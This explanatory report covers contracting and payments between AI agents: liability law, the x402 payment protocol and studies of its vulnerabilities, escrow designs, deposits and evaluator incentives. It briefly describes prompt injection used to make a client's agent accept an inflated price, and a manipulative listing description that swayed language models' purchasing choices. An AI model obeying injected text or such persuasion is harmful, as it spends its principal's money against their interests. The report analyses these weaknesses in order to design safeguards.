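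The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It binds nobody until a country enacts it, and unlike the older statutes it expressly covers non-deterministic systems. Under the published text (UNCITRAL, 2025), the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. Otherwise, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to perform them, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this.

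An optional article adds an exception under which the other side cannot rely on an action if the agent's principal could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the principal did not expect it. If the client's agent agreed to pay $10,000 for a $100 job, the provider could hardly claim that it did not notice, though it probably could if the price were $130. The exception should also apply to a provider that used prompt injection to obtain the agreement, since the provider would know that the client had not expected it, but the client would need to prove the attack. For deals between businesses, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, that companies could adopt without waiting for legislation.

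Under these rules, a payment mandate limits what an agent can pay but not necessarily what its principal can owe. The provider does not receive the mandate during price negotiations, so it cannot simply ask for the maximum. But if the client's agent accepts $130 in its messages, which exceeds the cap, the credential provider will block the payment and the principal may still owe $130. Courts generally treat human agents this way too. A secret limit on an agent's authority often does not protect the principal against an outsider who had reason to think the agent had that authority. A principal that wants the cap to limit its debts as well as its payments should have its agent disclose the cap before agreeing to anything, although this somewhat weakens its bargaining position.

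A 2026 ruling on shopping agents dealt with access to a website and did not address contracts. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that shops in users' password-protected Amazon accounts. Amazon alleged that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke the site's terms of service. A district court granted a preliminary injunction on March 9, 2026, reasoning that Amazon had not authorised the access, regardless of what its users had allowed (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). On August 4, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. It held that, under the federal anti-hacking statute, the user accesses the site, not the AI tool (Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026)).

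Like UETA, the ruling treats the software as its user's tool. But the ruling depends on how this particular assistant works, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that claims based on contract, tort and intellectual property remain open. The case has also gone back to the district court. Websites may therefore still be able to exclude agents through their terms of service.

### When nobody knows who the other side is

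All of these rules assume that the injured party can find someone to hold responsible. When it can, ordinary law may be enough. A Canadian tribunal, for example, held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its chatbot. If an unidentified provider takes the $100 and disappears, the client may have a valid claim against whoever ran the agent, but it does not know whom to sue.

The payment system is often the best means of identifying a merchant and recovering money from it. A merchant that accepts cards has usually had to identify itself to a bank or payment company, and card networks have procedures for reversing charges. AP2's mandates and receipts can show such a network what the user authorised and what the merchant accepted. They don't show whether the service was satisfactory, and AP2 leaves dispute handling to others. A stablecoin payment to an anonymous account usually involves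 no similar identity check or procedure for reversing the payment.

An intermediary that knows the provider's identity could disclose it, if the two sides arranged this beforehand. Some courts also let a claimant sue an unknown defendant and then order a hosting company or a currency exchange to identify the customer. If that costs $2,000 in legal fees, no client will do it to recover $100. It may be worthwhile for a platform or a public authority, because a provider that has cheated 500 clients out of $100 each has taken $50,000.

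Knowing a provider's name also helps a client less if the name belongs to a shell company with no assets. A client might prefer an anonymous provider backed by a solvent insurer to a named one that cannot pay. The blockchain registries of ERC-8004 can give a provider a lasting identifier, but this does not establish the provider's legal identity, and one operator can register many identifiers. If the client cannot enforce a claim in court against either the provider or a guarantor, it needs protection in place before it hands over the $100.

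## How agents pay each other

A mandate can show that a client's agent may spend $100, but it doesn't move the money. Cards can move the money for a pair of shoes, but they work poorly for very small purchases. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) points out that the fee on a 3-cent card payment can exceed the 3 cents. An agent that buys single database lookups or short answers from a language model needs a cheaper way to pay, ideally one that doesn't require an account with every seller.

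x402 is the most widely used protocol for such payments. Coinbase introduced it in May 2025, and a foundation under the Linux Foundation took over its governance on April 2, 2026. The name comes from the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", which the HTTP standard reserved in 1997 for a future payment system.

### One x402 payment, step by step

Suppose an agent wants to look up a postal address in a database that charges one cent. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, describe a sequence that would run as follows:

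1. **Request.** The buyer's agent asks the seller's server for the address.
2. **Price.** The server replies with code 402 and its terms: the amount, the token, the blockchain and the account to pay.
3. **Authorisation.** The buyer signs a message that permits one transfer of one cent in USDC, a dollar stablecoin, to that account. The message includes an expiry time and a nonce, a number that the token's contract accepts only once. The buyer then repeats its request with the message attached.
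4. **Verification.** The seller forwards the message to a facilitator, a service that checks payments and submits them to the blockchain on sellers' behalf. The facilitator checks the signature, amount, recipient, expiry and balance.
5. **Work.** The seller looks up the address.
6. **Settlement.** The facilitator submits the transfer and pays the network's fee, known as gas. The cent moves to the seller.
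7. **Release.** The seller sends the address.

The facilitator never holds the buyer's money, and it can't change the amount or the recipient because the signature covers both. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the authorisation is valid for 106 seconds.

Verifying a payment authorisation does not reserve the money, so the buyer can still spend its balance elsewhere before settlement. The seller may therefore do the work and go unpaid, though it can still withhold the result. After settlement, the buyer bears the risk because it has paid but not yet received the result. Some sellers save time by releasing the result right after verification, but if settlement then fails, the buyer has the result and the seller has not been paid.

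The $100 job has the same gaps. If its price, cost and value were all 10,000 times smaller, the client would still need to think delivery was more than 71% likely to justify paying first. But a buyer can try 20 unknown sellers at a cent each, lose at most 20 cents, and return to the ones that delivered. At $100 each, the same trial could cost $2,000. A seller of one-cent lookups also has little to gain from cheating a buyer that might come back thousands of times.

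The client could try to make the large job more like the small one by paying a cent for each of 10,000 records, so that neither side has much at risk at any moment. However, Wang and colleagues counted about $202,000 in network fees across some 120 million transactions, or roughly 0.17 cents each. At that rate the fees would come to $17, a fifth of the $80 that the two sides stand to gain. The client would also have to check the records as they arrived, and some of the work can't be split by record, such as finding duplicate customers, which requires looking at the whole table.

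### Final transfers and chargebacks

A card payment also separates checking from paying, but it gives both sides more protection. When a shop requests authorisation, the bank that issued the card checks the customer's credit and places a hold on the amount. The shop collects the money later. If the goods never arrive, the customer can ask the bank for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the shop. x402 has no hold, no bank to guarantee the buyer's payment and no chargeback. Once a stablecoin transfer settles, the buyer can recover the money only if the seller returns it or a court or other authority intervenes.

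Chargebacks would make paying first much less risky for the client. If *p* is again the chance of delivery and *r* is the chance of recovering the money after non-delivery, the client's expected gain becomes 40*p* − 100(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). With an 80% chance of a refund, the client breaks even when the chance of delivery is 33%, down from 71% without chargebacks.

The provider bears the cost of this protection. A client that receives a good table, falsely complains and wins the dispute leaves the provider $60 worse off. If a share *q* of clients did this, the provider would earn an average of 40 − 100*q* dollars per job and lose money once *q* passed 40%. A final transfer protects the provider from false complaints but leaves the client exposed to a provider that never delivers.

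Other payment protocols differ in how much of the card system they keep. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) describes the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, as a way for machines to pay for services such as AI models. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and Stripe, connects AI assistants to shops.

| Protocol | What the buyer authorises | What settles | What can be reversed |
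|---|---|---|---|
| x402 | One exact transfer, or charges up to a cap | A stablecoin transfer | Nothing, unless the seller agrees to a refund |
| MPP | One payment, or a session with a spending limit | A stablecoin transfer or a card charge | Card charges, under card rules |
| ACP | One purchase from one merchant, up to a set amount | A charge through the merchant's payment company | Card charges, under card rules |

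ACP appeared in September 2025, when OpenAI used it to let people buy products inside ChatGPT. In March 2026 OpenAI left payment to merchants' own checkouts and concentrated on helping people find products. MPP appeared that same month. Card networks are also pursuing payments between machines, and Mastercard has a service called Agent Pay for Machines. A seller can also combine x402 with AP2 mandates.

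### Where x402 payments went wrong

Three security studies in 2026 looked for ways x402 could allow delivery without payment or payment without delivery. For *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) sent more than 25,000 payment requests on local and public test networks, audited three software kits that sellers use to accept x402 payments, and probed four live endpoints that take test money. Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators that handled 99% of the x402 transactions the team observed.

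Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, tested the official software kits and a commercial service that sells AI answers. They began with five invariants, conditions that should hold in every sale:

- **Payment integrity.** Every delivery has a confirmed transfer from the buyer to the seller.
- **Value consistency.** The transfer covers the agreed price.
- **Context binding.** A payment works only for the item the buyer signed for.
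- **Authorisation uniqueness.** The seller accepts each authorisation once.
- **Execution conservation.** Costly work starts only after the payment is confirmed or locked.

The researchers found ways to break all five. The table gives examples from the three studies.

| Guarantee that failed | Test result | Who lost | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One payment buys one delivery | Li and colleagues received 248 deliveries for one settled payment | Seller | Record each payment as used before releasing anything |
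| The payment covers the work | Ling and colleagues received 50 AI answers, and only 4 payments settled | Seller | Lock the maximum price before starting |
| A payment works only for its own item | In 100 of 100 rounds, Ling and colleagues obtained a different item at the same price | Seller, which got the price but lost control of access | Put a hash of the full request in the signed message |
| Non-payers get nothing | In a test by Li and colleagues, a web cache served paid content to 1,000 of 1,000 unpaid requests | Seller | Forbid shared caches to store paid responses |
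| A buyer that pays is served | Li and colleagues' test buyer paid and received another demand for payment | Buyer | Name the facilitator in the signed message and let no one else settle it |
| The facilitator makes only the agreed transfer | Wang and colleagues got one facilitator to submit an unrelated transaction | Facilitator | Allow only a fixed list of operations |

Most of the failures come from the gap between verification and settlement. The blockchain reliably rejects a repeated authorisation, but it has no record of how many copies of an answer the seller has sent. The 248 deliveries came from the strongest round of a stress test, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary trade. Ling and colleagues tested Coinbase's own facilitator with a shop they had set up, and saw duplicate deliveries in 3 of 50 rounds.

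The buyer that paid but got nothing was affected by a different weakness. Anyone who sees the signed message on its way to the seller can submit it to the blockchain first. The money still goes to the seller, but the seller's own attempt to settle then fails, and its software treats the request as unpaid. The attacker earns nothing directly, so the attack is more useful for sabotage than for theft. The seller could discover that it had been paid by checking the blockchain for the transfer.

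x402's standard signature covers only the payee, amount and expiry, so unlike AP2's mandates, it doesn't tie a payment to a specific item. Ling and colleagues examined a registry of 24,875 paid resources and found that 38% of the hosts offered several at the same price, which is the condition for swapping one for another. These hosts are exposed to swaps, but the figure doesn't measure how many have suffered losses.

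#### Rules for facilitators

Wang and colleagues wrote eight rules for facilitators because thousands of sellers rely on the same few. Four define when a payment counts as made. A facilitator must reject a payment that doesn't match the seller's terms, lacks a valid signature or has expired, and it must not report success until the transfer is on the blockchain. The other four mostly protect the facilitator's own money. They require it to reject payments that are worthless or cannot settle, cap fees, repeat its checks just before settlement, and carry out only approved operations.

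All 15 facilitators broke at least one rule, and the study recorded 49 violations. Fourteen did not reject a payment early enough when it could not succeed, and fourteen did not repeat the checks. The study derived 31 weaknesses from these violations but demonstrated only six: two that gave buyers free service, one that put a facilitator's assets at risk, and three that increased the fees a facilitator had to pay. It reports strong evidence for the other 25 but did not fully test them, partly to avoid harming real businesses. By early February 2026, Coinbase and two other operators had confirmed six vulnerabilities and fixed some of them, so current software may have fewer flaws than these counts suggest.

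#### What the repairs cost

A seller can avoid most unpaid deliveries by waiting for settlement. A small risk remains because a blockchain occasionally drops a recent block and the payments in it. In simulations by Li and colleagues that assumed a 5% chance of such a reversal, up to 5.18% of deliveries lost their payment, but they saw no reversals on the public test network. They recommend waiting for at least 3 further blocks for items under $1 and 12 for items over $10. With a new block every two seconds, the median waits in their simulation were 6 and 25 seconds. A 25-second wait would be a nuisance for an address lookup but would hardly matter for a data-cleaning job.

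A seller of AI answers may not know the price until the model has finished, which makes it harder to wait for payment before doing the work. x402 therefore has a second scheme, in which the buyer signs a maximum amount and the seller charges for what was used. In the test with 50 answers, the buyer had approved one cent in total. The seller's software checked each request against that cent without reserving any of it, then delivered answers worth 4.7 cents and collected 0.1 cents. Holding back each answer until its payment settles would stop buyers from getting answers without paying, but the seller would still bear the cost of computing the unpaid ones. Locking the maximum amount in advance protects the seller fully but adds fees and delay.

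A seller that always gets paid can still lose money if its costs are hidden. Reasoning models produce "thinking" text that the buyer never sees, and two answers of the same length can need very different amounts of it. Suppose an answer costs the seller between 1 and 9 cents, but the price depends only on the visible text. If the price is 1 cent, the most expensive answers cost the seller nine times what they bring in, and if it is 9 cents, buyers of the cheapest answers pay nine times the cost. The best compromise is 3 cents, the square root of 1 × 9, which is three times the lowest cost and a third of the highest. Ling and colleagues proved that no price based on visible output alone can do better. The seller has to either cap the hidden text or charge for it, and if it charges, the buyer needs a way to check how much was produced.

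In a prototype built by Ling and colleagues, a set of defences stopped all 500 attacks and added about 28 milliseconds to a one-second request. The prototype did not cover the item-swapping flaw, which can't be fixed without changing what the buyer signs. Ling and colleagues also chose the attacks themselves, so an adversary who studied the defences might do better.

These repairs ensure that delivery and payment happen together, but they don't stop a seller from collecting $100 and delivering a bad table. Li and colleagues excluded fully malicious sellers from their analysis of the payment steps, but tested how such a seller might attract customers. When they added one listing with a carefully written description to a catalogue, three language models chose it in 69% to 72% of their decisions.

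### How much agents really buy

By September 2026, the analytics company Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain. According to FintecDaily, the total across all blockchains exceeded 165 million payments worth more than $50 million. The average was about 30 cents, but a few large transfers pull it up. On Base, 87% of the payments were between a hundredth of a cent and 10 cents. Access to AI models was the largest category. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports faster spending and repeated topping-up of wallets, which would suggest that developers now use such payments routinely.

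But the number of payments is a poor measure of trade. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that anyone with an interest in the figure can inflate it almost for free. The facilitator pays the network fee, and the blockchain doesn't show who controls the two accounts, so one person can pay themselves a thousand times. It also doesn't show whether an agent made the payment. Hodge concludes that most x402 volume does not come from agents and that much of it is not commerce.

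Estimates of the artificial share vary. The data company Artemis looks for wallets that buy from themselves and for money that returns to its source. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports that Artemis's filter flagged an average of 64% of transactions between November 2025 and early February 2026, and 90% on the worst day. Forkast cites a later Artemis estimate of about 50%. Artemis keeps the filter's details secret so that cheats can't adapt to it, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the results. Visa's *Agentic Payments* uses Artemis data up to April 21, 2026, with identified wash trades and tests removed. Vaughn's *Visa/Artemis* (2026) uses the Visa and Artemis data to give a total of 109.6 million transactions averaging 14 cents, or about $15 million.

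Shen and colleagues examined one x402 settlement contract on Base and found the same money passing through it repeatedly. Through September 1, 2026, the contract had handled 432,913 payments worth $130,171, and $103,687 of that moved on a single day in December 2025. Much of that day's volume began as one payment of $9,997, which accounts repeatedly split in half and passed on. At least 42% of the day's total came from counting the same dollars more than once. The contract's busiest month was March 2026, when 240,098 payments added up to only $326. By August it handled just 1,098 payments. Many facilitators don't use this contract, so these figures are weak evidence of x402's total size, but they show that either the payment count or the dollar value can be misleading on its own.

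Genuine spending is probably in the tens of thousands of dollars a day. Forkast puts it at $28,000 to $40,000. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that filtered volume fell 77% from a peak of $5.15 million in November 2025. The peak appears to be a monthly figure, which would leave about $1.2 million a month, or $38,000 a day. The two estimates agree, but they may rest partly on the same data.

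CryptoSlate also estimates that approving a payment by hand costs 3 to 10 cents if a person's time is worth $25 an hour. Most x402 payments are worth less than that, so an agent making them needs standing permission to spend, and its principal will notice a bad purchase late or not at all. This is acceptable while the typical purchase costs less than 10 cents, but the data-cleaning job costs a thousand times as much. The payment records contain almost no evidence that strangers' agents make deals of that size.

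## Escrow and deposits

An agent that buys one-cent lookups can afford to lose a payment occasionally. On a $100 job, the client needs protection before it pays, and the provider needs some before it starts work. Escrow partly protects both by locking the payment until the work arrives. The main difficulty is deciding whether the work has arrived.

### Why two agents cannot do it alone

*Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, defines a fair exchange by three requirements. The exchange must succeed if both parties are honest and both items match their descriptions. It must eventually end for every honest party. If someone cheats, no honest party may lose anything of value.

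Even and Yacobi proved in 1980 that two parties cannot guarantee all this just by sending each other messages. One message must complete the client's copy of the table. If the provider sends that message only after it has the money, there is a moment when it has the money and the client does not have the table, and the provider can stop there. If the money comes last instead, the client can take the table and stop before paying. Adding more messages moves this moment but does not remove it.

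Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that even on networks with predictable timing, fair exchange needs some process that every participant trusts in advance. Such proofs apply only to guaranteed fairness, so they don't rule out arrangements in which cheating is possible but unprofitable. The trusted party also doesn't have to be a person or a company. A smart contract can fill the role if both agents trust the blockchain it runs on.

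### Calling the third party only when something goes wrong

The simplest solution is an intermediary that collects the goods and the money, checks both and passes them on. The intermediary has to handle every trade, including the great majority in which nobody cheats. In 1998, Asokan, Shoup and Waidner published an "optimistic" protocol for exchanging digital signatures, in which the third party acts only if one side cheats or crashes. Either side can force the exchange to end promptly and fairly without the other's cooperation.

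A version for goods and payments, which Pagnia and colleagues describe, would work like this for the table:

1. The provider encrypts the table with a random key. It then encrypts that key so that only the third party can open it, signs the package and sends everything to the client.
2. The client pays.
3. The provider sends the key, and the client opens the table.
4. If the key never comes, the client takes the package and proof of payment to the third party, which recovers the key.

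If one trade in a hundred goes wrong, the third party handles one case instead of a hundred. However, if the provider encrypted junk in step 1, the third party can prove who cheated but cannot produce a clean table. Signatures are easier to exchange because the receiver can confirm cryptographically that the package contains a valid signature before giving up anything.

The client's chance of a refund depends on how it paid. Pagnia and colleagues recommend that the side whose item the third party can revoke should send first. The third party can revoke a card payment but not a settled stablecoin transfer, so a client that paid in stablecoins would have evidence against the provider but no refund. *Fairness in Electronic Commerce* calls this weak fairness, meaning that the honest side has enough proof to start a dispute later. Such proof is worth little if nobody can identify the provider.

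### Swapping tokens with a hash and a deadline

If both items are tokens on blockchains, the agents need no human or company in the middle. They can use a hash time-locked swap. Say the client wants to trade 100 dollar tokens on one blockchain for the provider's 90 euro tokens on another:

1. The client picks a random secret and computes its hash. It locks the dollars in a contract that pays the provider if the provider presents the secret within 48 hours, and otherwise returns them.
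2. The provider locks the euros under the same hash, for the client, with a limit of 24 hours.
3. The client presents the secret to collect the euros, which makes the secret public.
4. The provider uses the secret to collect the dollars.

If the client never reveals the secret, both sides get their tokens back. The second lock has to expire well before the first. If both expired at the same time, the client could collect the euros in the final seconds and take back its dollars before the provider could react.

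In a swap of this kind, a provider that goes offline after step 3 can miss its deadline and lose the euros without receiving anything in return. The client also has up to 24 hours to watch the exchange rate, and can complete the swap if the rate moves in its favour or let it lapse otherwise.

*Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) explains that swaps of blockchain assets are easier than selling a file because they only change ownership records that the blockchains already keep. If an agent locks $100 in a contract for whoever reveals the key to an encrypted table, the contract can check that the key has the right hash, but not whether the table is accurate.

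### What a contract cannot see

A program on a blockchain can read only what is on the blockchain. Anything else has to come from an oracle, a person or service that reports outside facts, and the program cannot tell on its own whether a report is true. This is called the oracle problem. It is clearest with physical goods. Schwartzbach (2020) points out in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* that no program can establish whether a parcel reached its buyer.

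A cleaned table is digital, so the parties can sometimes write a test for the contract to run. But Pagnia and colleagues warn that a seller who knows the test can deliver something designed only to pass it. In their example, a buyer checks a text by scanning for certain keywords, so the seller strings those words together. A provider could likewise pass a test for missing postcodes by inventing postcodes. Without a reliable test, the contract depends on an evaluator's report, which makes the evaluator an oracle.

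### An ERC-8183 job from start to finish

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) builds a protocol around such an evaluator. It is a draft standard for jobs on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts. Each job has a client, a provider and an evaluator, as well as a description and an expiry time. The client names the evaluator when it creates the job and cannot replace it later. The table shows what happens to the client's $100.

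| Change of state | Who can trigger it | Where the $100 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Open to Funded | Client, once the price is set | Into the contract |
| Open to Rejected | Client | Nowhere, as the client has not paid yet |
| Funded to Submitted | Provider | Stays in the contract |
| Funded to Rejected | Evaluator | Back to the client |
| Submitted to Completed | Evaluator | To the provider, minus any fees |
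| Submitted to Rejected | Evaluator | Back to the client |
| Funded or Submitted to Expired | Anyone, after the expiry time | Back to the client |

When the provider submits the work, the contract stores a short reference to it, such as its hash. The provider sends the table itself through another channel.

The client cannot withdraw the money on its own between funding and expiry, so the provider can start work without worrying that the payment will disappear. The expiry rule protects the client, who can get a refund if the evaluator disappears or does nothing. But the refund is available even after the provider has submitted the work. If the provider delivers a good table on Thursday, the job expires on Friday and the evaluator does nothing until Saturday, the client can keep the table and recover the $100. A careful provider would insist on a late expiry, or show the table only to the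 evaluator until the payment is released.

The standard allows the client to be its own evaluator. This saves a fee and suits a client with a reputation to protect, but it again exposes the provider to an anonymous client that can reject a good table, use it anyway and leave the provider $60 worse off. A contributor to the discussion thread on *ERC-8183* describes the opposite case, in which one party secretly controls both the provider's and the evaluator's addresses. That party can submit useless work, approve it and collect the $100, while the public record shows an ordinary completed job.

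The victim in either case cannot appeal, because the specification has "no dispute resolution or arbitration" and makes rejection and expiry final. Several people in the thread objected to parts of this design. One proposed an arbitrator above the evaluator. Another wanted a route from Rejected back to Funded, so that a provider could fix a small fault without a new contract. A third argued that because most trades go well, *ERC-8183* should make payment the default and use the blockchain only for disputes. Crapis and colleagues chose a small core that others can extend with "hooks", extra contracts that run before or after each step. Developers can use a hook to add an appeal, but two strangers then have to agree on which hook to trust.

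In the sample code published with the standard, an administrator can replace the contract's code. The administrator can also raise the fees in the middle of a job, because the contract looks up the rates only when the evaluator approves. The combined fees can reach 100% of the payment. These powers conflict with the usual description of a smart contract, in which no single party can override the rules. The sample code also omits the specification's requirement that the client state the price it expects when it deposits the money, which prevents the provider from raising the price just beforehand.

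ERC-8183 has seen limited use so far. *SoK* (Mao, Wang et al., 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, reports that it remained specific to the platform of Virtuals Protocol, a company that helped write it. The survey also cites an unaudited estimate from ERC-8183's backers that agents on that platform had paid each other more than $3 million without escrow or verification.

### How large a deposit the provider needs

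With escrow, a provider that delivers nothing is no longer paid automatically, but it may still seek the evaluator's approval. A deposit that the provider loses if the evaluator rejects its work makes this less attractive. The $100 job shows how large the deposit has to be.

Let *B* be the provider's deposit. The evaluator rejects bad work with probability *q* and good work with probability *r*. If it approves the work, the provider receives $100 and its deposit back. If it rejects the work, the provider gets no payment and loses *B*. Good work costs the provider $60 to produce, and bad work costs nothing.

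- An honest provider expects 100(1 − *r*) − *rB* − 60, which equals 40 − *r*(100 + *B*).
- A provider that shirks expects 100(1 − *q*) − *qB*, which equals 100 − *q*(100 + *B*).

Honest work pays at least as well as shirking when (*q* − *r*)(100 + *B*) ≥ 60. The provider saves 60 by not doing the work and has 100 + *B* at stake when the evaluator decides. An honest provider will take the job only if it expects no loss, which requires *r*(100 + *B*) ≤ 40.

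If the evaluator never rejects good work (*r* = 0), it has to catch 60% of bad work when there is no deposit. A $100 deposit doubles the stake and lowers that to 30%, and a $500 deposit lowers it to 10%. If the evaluator sometimes rejects good work, those mistakes limit how far a larger deposit can make up for its failure to catch bad work.

| Good work rejected (*r*) | Bad work the evaluator must catch, no deposit | The same, $100 deposit | Largest deposit an honest provider accepts |
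|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 30% | No limit |
| 10% | 70% | 40% | $300 |
| 20% | 80% | 50% | $100 |
| 30% | 90% | Provider declines | $33 |
| 40% | 100% | Provider declines | $0 |

The two conditions together require *q* to be at least 2.5 times *r*, where 2.5 is the price divided by the provider's profit (100/40). If the evaluator's ratio is lower than this, no deposit can satisfy both conditions. A job with a thinner profit margin would require a higher ratio.

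The deposit needed therefore depends on how the evaluator is careless. If it inspects half the tables and approves the rest unseen, *q* = 0.5 and *r* = 0, and a deposit of $20 is enough to keep the provider honest. If it inspects half and tosses a coin for the rest, it catches more bad work (*q* = 0.75) but also rejects a quarter of good work (*r* = 0.25). Only deposits between $20 and $60 then keep the provider in the deal and honest, and even at $20 the honest provider's expected profit drops from $40 to $10. If the evaluator never inspects anything, *q* = *r*, and shirking is more profitable than honest work whatever the deposit.

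Deposits tie up money even when nobody forfeits them. A provider with 1,000 open jobs and a $100 deposit on each has to lock up $100,000, which an established company can do more easily than a newcomer. The core of ERC-8183 requires no deposit from the provider, so *B* is zero unless a hook adds one.

### Deposits on both sides and no evaluator

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari designed an escrow that works without an evaluator by requiring deposits from both sides. The contract must have the hash of the correct file in advance. Suppose the client is buying an existing file for $100 and each side deposits $100. The provider deposits first, then the client adds its deposit and the price, so the contract holds $300. The provider sends the file, encrypted and signed, and the client responds to the contract.

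| Client's response | Client receives | Provider receives |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the file | $100 | $200 |
| Complains, and the hash shows the wrong file | $200 | $0 |
| Complains, and the hash shows the right file | $0 | $200 |
| Submits unreadable evidence | $0 | $0 |
| Does nothing | $0 | $0 |

The contract destroys whatever it pays to neither side, apart from the cost of running the check. If the client does nothing, the money stays locked forever. (The figures ignore network fees.)

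A client that has received the right file does best by accepting, since every other response costs it $100. The provider can foresee this, so it does best by sending the right file. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari proved that honesty on both sides is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which every player's plan remains its best choice at each stage of the game.

The result covers standard software or a published dataset, but not the cleaning job, because nobody can know the hash of the cleaned table until the job is done. The proof also assumes that neither side will pay to hurt the other. A provider that sends unreadable data forfeits its $100 deposit, but the client then has no valid evidence to submit and loses $200. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari acknowledge that their analysis leaves out malicious parties and suggest larger deposits as a partial remedy, but these would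 also increase the victim's loss.

A purely selfish client can exploit the same feature. Once it has the file, it could demand $150 from the provider and threaten to do nothing unless it is paid. Ordinarily the provider could ignore this threat, because carrying it out would cost the client $100. But the client can put its response under the control of a second smart contract that accepts the file only after the $150 arrives. The provider then gets $0 if it refuses and $200 − $150 = $50 if it pays, so it pays. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) examines this problem for Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's contract and for one by Schwartzbach. The problem arises because any party that can use a blockchain escrow can also use the blockchain to bind itself. Whichever party binds itself first has the advantage. If the provider had already bound itself never to pay extra,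 the client would have no reason to make the threat.

Checking the escrow's code does not remove this risk. *Extracting Smart Contracts Tested and Verified in Coq* (2020) presents a similar contract with a computer-checked proof that it pays out correctly. For a $100 sale, the buyer's confirmation would release $100 to the buyer and $300 to the seller. The proof assumes that both parties follow the protocol to the end, but the paper notes that a buyer who has received the goods can choose not to confirm.

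### Challenge periods and juries

Treating silence after a deadline as acceptance would deal with clients that disappear. In Schwartzbach's contract, the client puts $100 in escrow, and the provider collects it after delivery unless the client objects in time. To object, the client must bet *λ* that an arbiter will agree with it. The provider can then either give up, which returns the $100 and the bet to the client, or match the bet and go to the arbiter. The winner then receives 100 + *λ*, and the loser's *λ* pays the arbiter.

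The size of the bet depends on the arbiter's error rate, *γ*. An honest provider should be willing to contest a false complaint, which requires 100(1 − *γ*) > *λγ*. A provider that shirked should prefer to give up, which requires 100*γ* < *λ*(1 − *γ*). If the arbiter is wrong 10% of the time, any bet between about $11 and $900 satisfies both conditions. At 40% the range narrows to about $67 to $150, and at 50% no bet satisfies both. Schwartzbach proved that no other way of setting the bets avoids the 50% limit.

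If everyone knows the error rate and calculates correctly, nobody cheats and the arbiter never has to rule. But two honest agents would still sometimes disagree over what "clean" means, each expecting to win, and one of them would lose its bet.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, combines a challenge period with a deposit from the provider. The contract treats the work as good unless the client challenges it within a set time and posts a bond equal to the provider's deposit. If software cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents rules on it, and the contract pays out or confiscates money based on the ruling. An error discovered after the deadline affects only the provider's reputation. The proposal has not been tested in a market.

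Matching bonds discourage frivolous complaints, but they can discourage justified ones too. Suppose the loser forfeits its bond, and a client with a bad table thinks it has a chance *w* of winning. Challenging is profitable if 100*w* > *B*(1 − *w*), so the client needs more than a 50% chance of winning with a $100 bond and more than 83% with a $500 bond. A provider could therefore offer a large deposit to look trustworthy while making its work too risky to challenge. A challenge period also works only if clients keep checking. If they assume that the deposit has made providers honest, *q* falls and shirking becomes profitable again.

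#### Paying jurors to agree

Kleros, a dispute service on Ethereum, pays jurors to settle such cases. Jurors volunteer for a case, look at the evidence and vote. Those who vote with the majority earn a reward, and the rest pay a penalty. The design relies on the truth being a focal point, an answer that people pick when they need to match others without talking to them. Jurors who expect the others to vote for the truth do best by voting for it too. But if they expect the others to vote for whoever wrote the longer statement, they do best by voting that way instead. Schwartzbach noted in 2020 that no study had measured how often Kleros gets cases wrong, and called its reliance on truth as the focal point a conjecture.

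More jurors help if they err independently. If each is wrong 30% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 22% of the time and a majority of seven about 13%. Copies of one language model would tend to make the same mistakes, so seven of them might do little better than one. In the ERC-8183 thread, a developer of AI evaluators reported a small test in which three models from different companies judged 100 cases. They agreed on 49 of 50 clear cases and on 40 of 50 borderline ones. Two of the three were almost equally strict, so the panel had fewer distinct opinions than members. The developer had chosen the borderline cases, and agreement between models doesn't show that they are right.

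### The price of a false approval

An evaluator decides who gets the money, so a dishonest provider has a reason to bribe it. Once a provider has shirked, it gains $100 if the evaluator approves the work and loses its deposit, *B*, if the evaluator rejects it, so it would pay a bribe of up to $100 + *B*. The deposit discourages shirking, but it also raises the largest bribe a provider would pay after shirking. A provider deciding in advance whether to shirk and bribe would offer at most $60, because it could earn $40 honestly.

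To deter a bribe of up to $100 plus the deposit *B*, the evaluator's expected loss from a false approval has to exceed the bribe. If the evaluator posts a stake *S*, and someone detects and proves a false approval with probability *d*, this requires *dS* > 100 + *B*. With a $100 deposit and a 20% chance of detection, *S* has to exceed $1,000 to protect a job on which the evaluator might earn $5. The same stake cannot protect many jobs at once, because an evaluator with 50 such jobs open could collect up to $10,000 in bribes before losing its $1,000.

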